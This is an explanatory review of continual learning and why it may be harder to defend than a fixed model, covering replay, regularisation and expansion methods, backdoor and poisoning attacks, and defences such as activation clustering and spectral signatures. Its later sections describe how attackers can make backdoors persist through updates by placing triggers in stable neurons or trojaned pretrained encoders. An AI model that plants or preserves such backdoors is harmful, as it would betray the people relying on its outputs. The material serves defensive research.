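# Why continual learning is harder to defend than a fixed model: changing weights, replay and shared features

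## How continual learning works, and what defences for fixed models take for granted

Continual learning trains a machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks or a stream of data, usually without full access to earlier data. The usual alternative is a fixed model, which an organisation trains once on a single dataset and deploys without further updates. Fixed models go out of date. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that when new data arrive, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on both old and new data, which is expensive for a large network. A model that could keep learning would avoid most of that cost. It could also adapt on a phone or a robot, without a data centre.

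Continual learning would also give an attacker more opportunities, because corrupting part of the data stream may affect every later version of the model. There are four common reasons for thinking such a model is harder to defend than a fixed one: its weights keep changing, it retrains on stored examples, later tasks reuse features learned for earlier ones, and an attack can look like an ordinary change in the data. Judging these reasons requires knowing how continual learning works and how defenders check a fixed model.

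### Ten digits, two at a time

Researchers often study continual learning on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They split it into five tasks of two digits each. The model first trains on, say, 0 and 1 (about 12,000 images), then on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. During each task it receives only that task's images.

Ordinary training handles a sequence of tasks badly. Each training step moves the weights, the numbers inside the network, in the direction that lowers the error on the current images, and nothing keeps them at the values needed for 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of these many small changes on older tasks would mostly cancel out. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out much of the old skill, a problem called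 catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn all the tasks if the images arrive mixed together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of room in the network. Holding the weights nearly still reduces forgetting, but it also prevents the network from learning much that is new. This tension between keeping old knowledge (stability) and taking in more (plasticity) is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

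How much damage forgetting does depends on what the model has to answer at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguished three settings:

- In task-incremental learning, the model receives the image together with the information that it belongs to, say, the 2-and-3 task. It only has to choose between two digits.
- In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change. With digits the question might be "even or odd?", with no hint about which pair the image comes from. A filter that labels each month's network traffic as harmless or malicious is in the same position.
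- In class-incremental learning, the model has to pick the right digit out of all ten, again with no hint.

In their experiments, plain sequential training gave a final accuracy of 84.3% in the task-incremental setting, 60.1% in the domain-incremental setting and 19.9% in the class-incremental setting. The last figure is about what a model would score if it recognised only the two most recent digits. Training on all ten digits at once gave 98% or more in every setting.

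### Three families of methods

**Replay** means mixing examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one. After each task the system saves a few images to a replay memory, and during later tasks every training step uses a batch of new images and a batch drawn from that memory. In the 2022 experiments, the quantity to minimise while learning the $N$-th task was

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\,L_{\text{new}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)L_{\text{stored}}$$

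where each $L$ is the ordinary classification error on one of the two batches. The memory held 100 randomly chosen images per digit. That is very little, and the small number has a consequence that is easy to work out. During the fifth task the memory holds 800 images, and the 2,000 training steps draw 128 of them at a time, so each stored image comes up about 320 times. A new image comes up about 21 times. The formula also gives the stored batch four times the weight of the new one. Over that task, then, one stored image counts roughly sixty times as much in the training objective as one new image.

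Some replay methods keep no images and instead train a second network to generate imitations of the old ones. Others, such as A-GEM, use stored images to constrain training, so that each step changes the weights in a direction that lowers the error on new data without raising the error on a batch of stored images.

**Regularisation-based methods** add a penalty to the objective, so that learning the new task disturbs the old solution as little as possible. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. Suppose the network has learned task A and is now learning task B. EWC minimises

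$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary error on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. In effect, a spring of stiffness $F_i$ ties each weight to its old value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that if every spring is equally stiff, the network keeps task A but can't change enough to learn B well. So EWC gives stiff springs only to the weights that matter for A. It estimates $F_i$, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, by measuring how strongly the network's outputs on task A's data respond to a small change in weight $i$.

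The quality of this estimate affects accuracy. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) tested EWC on a harder benchmark of small colour photographs, again with ten classes learned in pairs and the pair known at test time. Accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with an exact calculation of $F_i$, and 83.4% with the shortcut in popular software libraries.

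Learning without Forgetting, or LwF, protects outputs where EWC protects weights. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed it for cases in which the old data are gone. Before training on 2 and 3, the system passes each new image through the old network and records the answer, even though the old network knows only 0 and 1. A picture of a 3 might come out as "70% zero, 30% one". As a description of the picture that is nonsense, but it is a usable record of how the old network behaves. Training then minimises

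$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_j y'_j \log \hat{y}'_j$$

where $y'_j$ is the recorded probability for old class $j$ and $\hat{y}'_j$ is the probability that the changing network now gives. (The primes mark a rescaling that gives small probabilities more weight.) New output units train alone at first, and after that all the weights train together. Li and Hoiem acknowledge the weak point, which is that images from the new task may be a poor sample of what the old task looked like.

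**Expansion** avoids the conflict by giving each task its own part of the network. In the design that Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) described in *Progressive Neural Networks*, the first task trains one column of layers. Its weights then freeze, and the second task gets a new column, which can also read the features computed by the first. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

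The first term inside the brackets is the column's own previous layer, and the sum covers the corresponding layers of all the older columns. The objective is the ordinary error on the new task, minimised over the new weights $W_{k,i}$ and $U_{k,j,i}$ alone. No training step can change an older column, so there is no forgetting. But the network grows with every task, and someone has to specify which column to use. Growth remains the main practical complaint. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) applies the design to robot skills and devotes much of its work to compressing the connections between columns, whose number grows with the square of the number of tasks.

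The table gives final accuracy on the digits, taken from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues. It represents expansion with a separate small network for each pair of digits, though these networks don't share features.

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
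| LwF | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% |
| Replay, 100 images per digit | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Separate network per pair | 99.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

When the model is given the pair of digits to choose between, nearly every method works. In the class-incremental setting, the two regularisation methods are hardly better than doing nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a network which keeps its ability to tell 0 from 1 while learning to tell 2 from 3 still doesn't learn to tell 1 from 2, because it is never trained on those digits together. Replay trains it on them together, which largely explains why replay dominates continual learning for images, as Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) note in *Amnesia*, and why so much of the security research concerns the replay memory.

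### Kinds of attack, and how researchers measure them

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants or performs badly. The simplest kind lowers accuracy overall. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail only on particular inputs or classes, for example by reading 7s as 1s. In continual learning, an attacker can also try to make the model forget an earlier task by corrupting the current task's data.

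A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The standard example is a road-sign classifier that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign, but reads all other signs correctly. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, use "data poisoning" only for attacks meant to degrade performance, while Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, treat a backdoor as one possible result of poisoning. The attacker's access matters more than this difference in terminology. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can alter some training examples and their labels but not the training process. One of the two attackers in Guo and colleagues' study can alter the code that computes the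 training error, which is a much stronger position.

Two measures describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the output the attacker chose. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as

$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

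where $f$ is the model, $y$ the true label of input $x$, and $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger added. A successful backdoor scores high on both. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, got there with 250 corrupted images in a training set of about 50,000: the model put roughly 90% of the triggered images in the wrong class, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93%, the same as a model with clean training data.

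For forgetting, the usual measure is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Let $R_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, and let $T$ now stand for the number of tasks. Then, in the form that *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

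If a model scores 99% on 0 and 1 just after learning them and 60% at the end of the sequence, that task contributes −39 points to backward transfer. Large negative values mean catastrophic forgetting. The sign differs between papers. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which reverses the sign, so lower is better. Average accuracy alone would hide forgetting, because a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model with the scores reversed.

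The accuracy measures cannot reveal a backdoor because they do not use inputs that contain the trigger. Only the attack success rate does, and a defender cannot compute it without knowing the trigger.

### How defenders check a fixed model

So defenders look for traces that a backdoor leaves elsewhere. Some methods search the training data, and others examine or repair the finished model.

Activation clustering belongs to the first group. Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST, with some images carrying a small mark in the corner and the label of the next digit up. The images labelled 6 therefore included both real 6s and marked 5s. The network classifies both as 6 but for different reasons, and the difference shows in its activations. The defender trains the network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, and sorts them by label. A standard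 clustering algorithm then divides the images within each label into two groups. It does this even when there is no poison, so the defender needs a second test. The simplest is to compare the groups' sizes. In the experiments, a clean class split roughly in half, while the corrupted images in a poisoned class ended up in their own group over 99% of the time. If the defender expects an attacker to control at most, say, 15% of a class, a group smaller than that is suspect. A slower test is to retrain the network without the suspect group and check whether the new network gives those images the same label.

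The method can fail when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a trigger that alters a single pixel in small colour photographs, where corrupted and clean images do not separate well.

Spectral signatures start from the same recorded activations but replace the two groups with a score for each image. For every label, the defender computes the average activation vector $\bar{R}$ and the direction $v$ along which the images of that label vary most. Image $x_i$ then gets the score

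$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is its activation vector. If a minority of the images carry a trigger, they pull the main direction of variation towards themselves and score high. The defender removes the top scorers, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images thought possible, and trains a new network from scratch on what remains. Tran and colleagues prove that such a separation exists whenever the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned vector is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, with $\sigma^2$ a bound on the spread of each group and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share. At a 5% share the distance must be at least $120\sigma^2$, and at 1% it must be $600\sigma^2$. The guarantee therefore gets harder to satisfy as the poison gets rarer, although the method may still work where the guarantee does not apply.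 In their experiments it often removed every corrupted image, and after retraining the trigger had almost no effect.

Trigger reconstruction works without the training data. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each of the digit model's ten labels, the defender uses optimisation to search for the smallest pattern that makes the model output that label when added to any clean image. Making the model read every digit as a 6 should normally require changing much of the image. If a few pixels are enough for one label but not for the other nine, that label probably has a backdoor, and the recovered pattern approximates the trigger. The approach depends on one trigger working on many images. Abbasi and colleagues report that reconstruction tools work well against reusable patches but poorly when the trigger differs from image to image.

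Defenders use pruning and fine-tuning to repair the model. Pruning assumes that some neurons respond to the trigger but are mostly inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network and deletes the least active neurons one by one, until accuracy on a trusted test set falls too far. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data, in the hope that the weights change enough for the model to forget the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) combines the two methods, and this removed most targeted backdoors completely. Against an attack that made a traffic-sign model give any wrong answer, it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%, and from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

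### What these defences need

Clustering and spectral signatures compare all the examples of a class with one another, so they need all the training data in one place. Spectral signatures also need the data again for retraining. A continual learner can sometimes meet the first requirement. In the class-incremental digits, every image labelled 6 arrives in the same task, so a defender could cluster those images before the system discards them. If the defender discovers the attack later, however, the discarded data is no longer available for retraining from scratch. In the traffic filter, "harmless" examples arrive every month, so the defender never has the full class to inspect.

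Both methods also need the poisoned share of the data to be small, or at least below a known limit. That is a reasonable assumption for a fixed dataset with many contributors. When data arrives as a sequence of tasks, the share depends on whether it is measured across the dataset, a task or a class. For example, 600 corrupted images are 1% of MNIST, 5% of a two-digit task and 10% of a single digit. An attacker who supplies an entire task can corrupt any share of it, and once more than half of a class is corrupt, a defence that treats the smaller group as poisoned will flag the clean images instead.

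Trigger reconstruction, pruning and fine-tuning need clean data that the defender can trust. Chen and colleagues present activation clustering as the first method of its kind to work without any. They mention earlier defences that needed 10,000 to 60,000 verified images for MNIST alone, and 60,000 is the size of its whole training set.

The last assumption is that the deployed model is the same one the defender inspected, so one successful check holds for as long as the model is in use. Hardly anyone states this assumption because it is so obvious for a fixed model.

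Continual learning weakens each of these assumptions. Every update changes the weights, so the deployed model is no longer the one the defender inspected. Replay trains repeatedly on a few stored images per class, so poisoned images that were a small share of the original data can be a large share of the memory. When later tasks reuse earlier features, the data that shaped those features may be gone by the time a fault appears, and the defender cannot inspect all the training data together. Clean new data also differ from the old, so a clean set from past tasks is a poor guide to whether the next task's data are clean.

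## The argument from design: what preserves knowledge can preserve an attack

Developers choose continual learning methods because they prevent forgetting, but these methods don't distinguish wanted skills from unwanted ones, so they can also preserve a backdoor. Forgetting could otherwise help the defender, because a model that loses its ability to recognize 0 and 1 while it learns 2 and 3 could gradually lose a backdoor in the same way. Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) make the fullest argument of this kind in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*. They focus on the Internet of Things, the networks of sensors, meters, cameras and industrial machines whose models need regular updates because equipment ages and people change their habits.

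Their four reasons are changing weights, replay, the reuse of earlier representations (the internal features a model computes from an input), and natural drift in the data, which can hide an attack.

*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022), an earlier paper, attributes the weakness to the opposite property, the learner's ability to adapt to new data. Both explanations could be right, since a learner can pick up the poison by adapting and then retain it because it is stable. But they are in tension, because a learner that adapts readily to poisoned data should adapt just as readily to the clean data that follow.

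A successful attack on a continual learner also doesn't prove that continual learning is harder to defend than a fixed model. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) found both kinds of model vulnerable with only 1% of the training data poisoned. But Tran and colleagues put a backdoor into an ordinary fixed classifier by poisoning about 0.5%. If continual learning is harder to defend, the reason must be what happens after the model trains on the poisoned data.

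### How contrastive learning could hold a trigger in place

Alfous and Kuniyilh make their argument about contrastive continual learning. Contrastive learning trains an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a representation, to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Inputs count as similar if they have the same label or, when there are no labels, if they are altered copies of one input, such as the same sensor reading with different random noise. Because it can work without labels, the method suits connected devices, which produce a lot of data but few labels.

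Chathoth (2026), in *Contrastive Continual Learning for Model Adaptability in Internet of Things*, gives the usual objective for task $t$:

$$L = L_{\text{contrast}}(D_t \cup M) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

Here $D_t$ is the new data, $M$ is the replay memory, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training preserves what the encoder learned before. With labels, the contrastive loss for one image $i$ is

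$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the image's representation, scaled to length 1, $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same label, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training lowers this loss by pulling image $i$ towards images with its label and pushing it away from the rest.

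The distillation term preserves similarities. Before each new task, the system saves a copy of the encoder. During the task, the old and new encoders both process every image in the batch, and for each pair of images they compute

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\kappa)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\kappa)}, \qquad L_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_{i,j} p^{\text{old}}_{ij}\log p^{\text{new}}_{ij}$$

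with $\kappa$ another constant. The penalty is smallest when the new encoder finds the same images similar as the old one did.

Suppose that, during the 6-and-7 task, an attacker adds some 7s with a small mark in the corner and the label 6. The contrastive loss pulls them towards the real 6s and away from the real 7s. Only the mark separates them from real 7s, so the encoder learns to place images according to the mark. The 8-and-9 task that follows contains no poisoned images. Alfous and Kuniyilh argue that, if the memory holds some of the marked images, each replay pulls them towards the 6s again without further action by the attacker, and the distillation term penalises any update that would move them away.

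Half of this argument depends on the method, because the pull that Alfous and Kuniyilh describe is absent from Co2L, the method they cite. Cha, Lee and Shin (2021) designed Co2L so that the loss uses stored images only to push new ones away. During the 8-and-9 task, it pulls 8s towards 8s and 9s towards 9s and pushes both away from the stored images, but it doesn't pull a stored marked 7 towards a stored 6. Only the distillation term keeps it near the 6s. Cha and colleagues' tests suggest that this term does most of the preserving. On small colour photographs with 200 stored images, accuracy was 53.6% without distillation and 65.6% with it. Adding stored images to the encoder's training without distillation raised accuracy only from 53.3% to 53.6%. The tests measured ordinary classes, so it is an inference that a trigger would behave the same way. The pull does exist in *Supervised Contrastive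 Replay*, a related method that puts new and stored images into the loss together.

### Why a new output layer would not help

A defender who discovers the attack might replace the output layer, which turns representations into labels. The new layer still receives only the representation $z$. If it is linear, with weights $u$ for the label 6, its scores for a marked 7 and a real 6 can differ by at most

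$$|u\cdot z_{\text{marked}} - u\cdot z_{\text{real}}| \le \|u\|\,\|z_{\text{marked}} - z_{\text{real}}\|$$

If the encoder's representation of the marked 7 is close enough to that of a real 6, any output layer that recognises real 6s by a comfortable margin will also classify the marked 7 as a 6. Co2L's normal procedure already replaces the output layer by training a new one on the finished encoder.

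Peng, Yang and colleagues measured this on fixed models in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025). They froze contrastively trained encoders that contained a backdoor and trained new linear output layers on three other image collections: everyday objects, traffic signs and house numbers. The attack still succeeded 98.7% to 99.7% of the time. Repairing the encoder with 5% of the clean training data cut the success rate to between 1.7% and 10.3%. The attacker in these tests had controlled the encoder's training, which is a stronger position than slipping images into one task. The tests also didn't train the models on any further tasks.

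Backdoors probably reach the hidden layers in ordinary continual learning too, if to a lesser degree. Alfous and Kuniyilh treat this depth as special to contrastive learning and say that backdoors in ordinary continual learning generally affect the output layer, but activation clustering and spectral signatures both detect poisoned images from the hidden-layer activations of ordinary classifiers. Those two defences need the marked images' activations to be separate from those of the real ones. They would have less to find if a contrastive loss pulled marked 7s in among the 6s, while a looser pull would leave the separate sub-cluster that Alfous and Kuniyilh suggest looking for.

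### Protected weights, rehearsed poison and frozen modules

In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) extend the reasoning to all three families of methods and then propose a defence.

If a backdoor depends on weights that a regularisation-based method protects, the penalty preserves the backdoor too. How well it does so should vary. EWC computes the stiffness of each spring as an average over the old task's data. If 5% of those data carry the trigger, then

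$$F_i = 0.95\,F_i^{\text{clean}} + 0.05\,F_i^{\text{trigger}}$$

EWC therefore penalizes changes to a weight that matters only to the trigger one-nineteenth as strongly as changes to a weight that matters equally strongly but only to clean images. It should preserve a backdoor best when the trigger relies on weights that clean images also need. Learning without Forgetting constrains the backdoor even less, because it records the old network's outputs on new images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the recorded outputs don't directly show the trigger's effect.

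Lin and colleagues are concerned that replay repeats the exposure, because a contaminated memory keeps showing the model the same link between trigger and label. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) makes the same argument for a model that detects network attacks. The memory persists from one update to the next, so an attacker who corrupts it once influences all later training. The attacker in that paper, however, can write to the memory directly and changes every stored label. An attacker who can only corrupt incoming data depends on the system storing it.

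Expansion methods freeze each task's module, so training on later tasks cannot overwrite it or remove an attack planted in it. Freezing also partly contains the attack, because the defender can discard the module and lose only that task. The loss is wider if later modules take its features as input, as they do in progressive networks.

Lin and colleagues add that removal has a price: updates aggressive enough to remove a backdoor can also damage what the model should remember.

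### What the argument is worth as evidence

Alfous and Kuniyilh report no experiments. They rate fixed models, ordinary continual learning and contrastive continual learning on four risks, from "moderate" to "very high", based on judgement rather than measurement. The ratings are also milder than the surrounding text. Ordinary continual learning gets the same "moderate" as a fixed model on two of the risks: how long a corrupted representation lasts and how easily a trigger can hide inside it. It does worse only on replay, which a fixed model does not use, and on federated learning, in which many devices contribute updates to a shared model. Contrastive continual learning gets the worst rating on all four risks.

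Their treatment of the central point is also uneven. They write that empirical studies have shown replay and distillation reinforcing an attack, but they cite none. In the same paragraph, they say it is unclear when a backdoor would fade by itself as new tasks arrive.

Lin and colleagues ran experiments to test their defence. They poisoned 5% of the data in every task, so the results can't show how long a backdoor lasts after the task in which it was planted.

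The argument explains how an attack could persist, and it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Each of the four claims implies a prediction, and each has a plausible alternative.

### Where the four claims could fail

If stability protects backdoors, the attack success rate should stay high as later clean tasks change the weights. The alternative is that these updates erase backdoors. Lin and colleagues say that traditional backdoors suffer from forgetting, and Guo and colleagues designed their attacks to persist, which would have been unnecessary if every backdoor persisted. But neurons that respond only to the trigger are mostly inactive on clean images, so clean training may barely change them.

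A useful test would track attack success alongside accuracy on the poisoned task's clean images. If both fall at the same rate, the model is just forgetting the task. If attack success falls while accuracy holds, the updates are helping the defender. Comparisons with fixed models need care, because a fixed model keeps any backdoor for as long as it is in service.

**Replay.** If the argument from design is right, a backdoor should last longer with replay than without it. But replay also repeats clean images, which may dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. In the digit example, one stored image counts about sixty times as much as one new image, whether or not it carries the mark. When the system picks images at random, the poisoned share of the memory matches that of the class on average. If 1% of the 6,000 or so images labelled 6 carry the mark, a random selection of 100 will contain one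 of them on average, and none about 36% of the time. In that case, replay would repeat only clean 6s for the rest of training. Replay is much more likely to reinforce the backdoor if the attacker can influence which images the system keeps, or can write to the memory.

**Shared features.** Poisoning one task should raise attack success on later tasks with clean data, unless all tasks share a trusted, frozen backbone, the part of a network that computes features for every task. Lin and colleagues build on such a backbone, trained beforehand on a large public image collection. This protection depends on the backbone being trustworthy. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who release a ready-made encoder containing a backdoor, and Peng and colleagues' results show that freezing such an encoder preserves the backdoor almost perfectly.

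If an attack looks like natural drift in the data, a filter strict enough to stop it should also reject real changes that the model needs to learn. This argument can apply only to some attacks, because poisoning doesn't always shift the data distribution. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attacks partly by whether they do. A competing view is that information from outside the data stream can distinguish attacks from natural drift.

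*The Platonic Defense* passes each image through the suspect encoder and several independently trained ones, and a small network scores whether the resulting representations could belong to the same image. A trigger moves the image into the wrong cluster only in the suspect encoder, so its representation no longer matches the others. A new camera or a change of season should affect all the encoders, so the representations should still match, but the method's tests covered attacks on fixed image encoders, not drift.

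For vibration sensors or electricity meters, there may be no independent encoder to check against. Some of the triggers that Alfous and Kuniyilh describe are also real operating conditions, such as a machine under high load or running at night. Even an uncompromised encoder would not flag these inputs, because they are genuine and only their labels are false. Detecting the false labels requires independent knowledge of the right answer, such as an engineer's inspection of the machine.

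## Measurements of how weights change, and whether backdoors survive

To test whether updates remove a backdoor, researchers need to plant it early, train the model on clean tasks afterwards and measure the attack success rate during that training. An early set of experiments on continual learners poisoned the last task instead.

In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar trained models on five tasks, each showing all ten digits at a different angle. In the last task, they added a frame too faint to see to 1% of the images and labelled those images 0. They then tested the models on first-task images, with the same frame on every digit except the 0s. Accuracy fell from 88% to 10% under EWC, and from 95% to 11% under generative replay, which trains on imitations of old images. The 0s made up about a tenth of the test images, so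 10% accuracy means that the models labelled nearly every framed digit 0. Accuracy on the other four tasks hardly changed.

Umer and Polikar called this a false memory and described it as deliberate forgetting. "Forgetting" is probably too strong, because they report the attacked models' first-task accuracy only with the frame present, and the models may have classified unframed digits as well as before. Their earlier papers had used a visible trigger (2020) or spread the poison over several tasks (2021). The new paper showed that poison in a single late task could affect images from a task the model had learned from clean data. But they didn't train the models any further after the poisoning, so they couldn't tell whether the backdoor would last.

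### Ordinary backdoors fade

In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained their initial models on half of MNIST or half of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with 10% of that data poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model 15 times on clean images, with no method to limit forgetting. For each round, they rotated the MNIST digits by another 4 degrees or shifted the photographs' colours a little further. Without updates, a model's accuracy would have dropped from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

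As the model was updated, its accuracy on the current images stayed level, while all three kinds of backdoor tested grew weaker. The backdoors faded faster when the data shifted more. This helps the defender, but accuracy on the current images doesn't measure how well the model still handled the original ones.

They also proved a result for a simplified case in which the training error has a single lowest point, like a bowl. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that clean data would give and $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ the weights after poisoning. Then

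$$\|\theta_{\text{mix}}-\theta_0\| \le \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0)\|}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

where $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the data, $\nabla L_p(\theta_0)$ measures how strongly the poisoned images pull on the clean model, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ describe how sharply the error curves upwards on poisoned and clean data. A larger poisoned share allows the weights to end up further from $\theta_0$. Enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution always brings them back, and the number of steps that the theorem allows for grows with $\alpha$.

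The loss of a real network has many minima, and fine-tuning can settle in one where the backdoor still works. The experiments also differed from the theory in that adding poisoned data beyond a certain share made the backdoor fade sooner.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues turned this into a defence by sharply increasing the size of the training steps at the start of each update and then reducing it again. In most cases the attack success rate fell below 50% after a single update, and accuracy on the current images after 15 updates was still 99% for digits and 91% for photographs. A continual learner may not be able to use this defence, because large steps also overwrite earlier tasks.

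### How far the weights move

Guo and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of parameter drift, the change in a model's weights from one update to the next, in a paper presented at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium. Four of the six algorithms they compared limit changes to what the network has learned: EWC; LwF; synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates each weight's importance during training; and context-dependent gating (XdG), which switches on a different set of neurons for each task. The other two use examples of earlier tasks, which deep generative replay (DGR) generates and A-GEM stores.

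The first measurement combined the weight changes between consecutive tasks into one number per algorithm. It used a small network with three hidden layers, trained on SplitMNIST (five tasks of two digits each), and was repeated ten times. The average was 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, as the methods' designs would suggest, since EWC penalises weight changes and A-GEM doesn't. The numbers have no natural unit and depend on the size of the network, so the ratio of about 2.4 is more informative than either figure.

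Five of the six algorithms changed the earlier layers more than the later ones, so a defender who monitored only the last layers would miss much of the drift. Only EWC changed the later layers more, as one might expect, because early layers usually detect simple features, such as edges, that many tasks need.

Guo and colleagues then tracked individual neurons in ResNet18, a larger image network, which they trained with A-GEM on SplitCIFAR10 (CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes each). After the first task, they picked the 200 neurons most important to it, as measured by the diagonal Fisher information, and 200 others at random. EWC uses the same measure to set how strongly it resists changes to each weight. Over the next four tasks, the important neurons moved by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. The paper's appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same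 comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the important neurons moved much less in both versions.

A-GEM has no springs, so something else must have kept those neurons still. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the tasks' use of different neurons. For each pair of tasks they divided the number of neurons that both used by the number that either used:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

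The highest value was 6.4%, between the fourth and fifth tasks. Two sets of 200 neurons with 24 in common would give about that figure. If later tasks barely use the first task's neurons, training on those tasks is unlikely to change those neurons much.

This fits poorly with the claim that later tasks reuse earlier features, but doesn't refute it. Tasks could still share features that are spread over many neurons, none of them important enough to be counted.

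### The same drift, with two outcomes

This kind of drift weakened ordinary backdoors. Guo and colleagues planted three existing types of backdoor in the first task of SplitCIFAR10, then trained ResNet18 on the remaining tasks with LwF. The first type used a fixed patch as its trigger, the second used a patch that varied between images, and the third used a faint pattern on correctly labeled images. Their success rates averaged 75%, 74% and 73%, respectively, over the five tasks.

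These averages include the early tasks, when the attacks still worked, so they understate the decline. If an attack succeeded every time on the first three of five tasks, an average of 75% would mean it succeeded only 37.5% of the time on the last two. Heat maps of a photograph of a dog showed the change under DGR. At first the patch had the most influence on the output, and the model answered "cat". At the second, third or fourth task, depending on the attack, the dog's face became the strongest influence and the answer went back to "dog".

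Guo and colleagues designed two attacks to survive later training. Both place the backdoor in parts of the network that are important to the attacked task and therefore likely to stay stable. In the first, the attacker alters the training code. In the second, the attacker controls the training of a single task, perhaps by publishing a pretrained model that others build on. In the same test under LwF, these attacks averaged 92% and 90%.

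The single-task attack worked about equally well against both families of methods. Its success rate averaged between 89% and 91% for each combination of family and network, across SplitMNIST, SplitCIFAR10 and PermutedMNIST, whose ten tasks each use a different order of the digits' pixels. The lowest single result was 82%. Average clean accuracy fell by at most about 5%. The attack also succeeded 86% of the time under LwF with an orange ball as the trigger. In a text classifier, with a baseball player's name as the trigger, its success rate was still 85% after ten tasks.

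A-GEM's larger drift therefore gave it no obvious protection, although the attack used more neurons against replay methods to compensate. The best evidence for the explanation is a control experiment in which Guo and colleagues put the same backdoor in either randomly chosen or stable neurons. It failed from the second task onwards in the random neurons but lasted through all five tasks in the stable ones. So which weights change matters at least as much as how far they move in total. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) makes the same point about regularisation-based methods.

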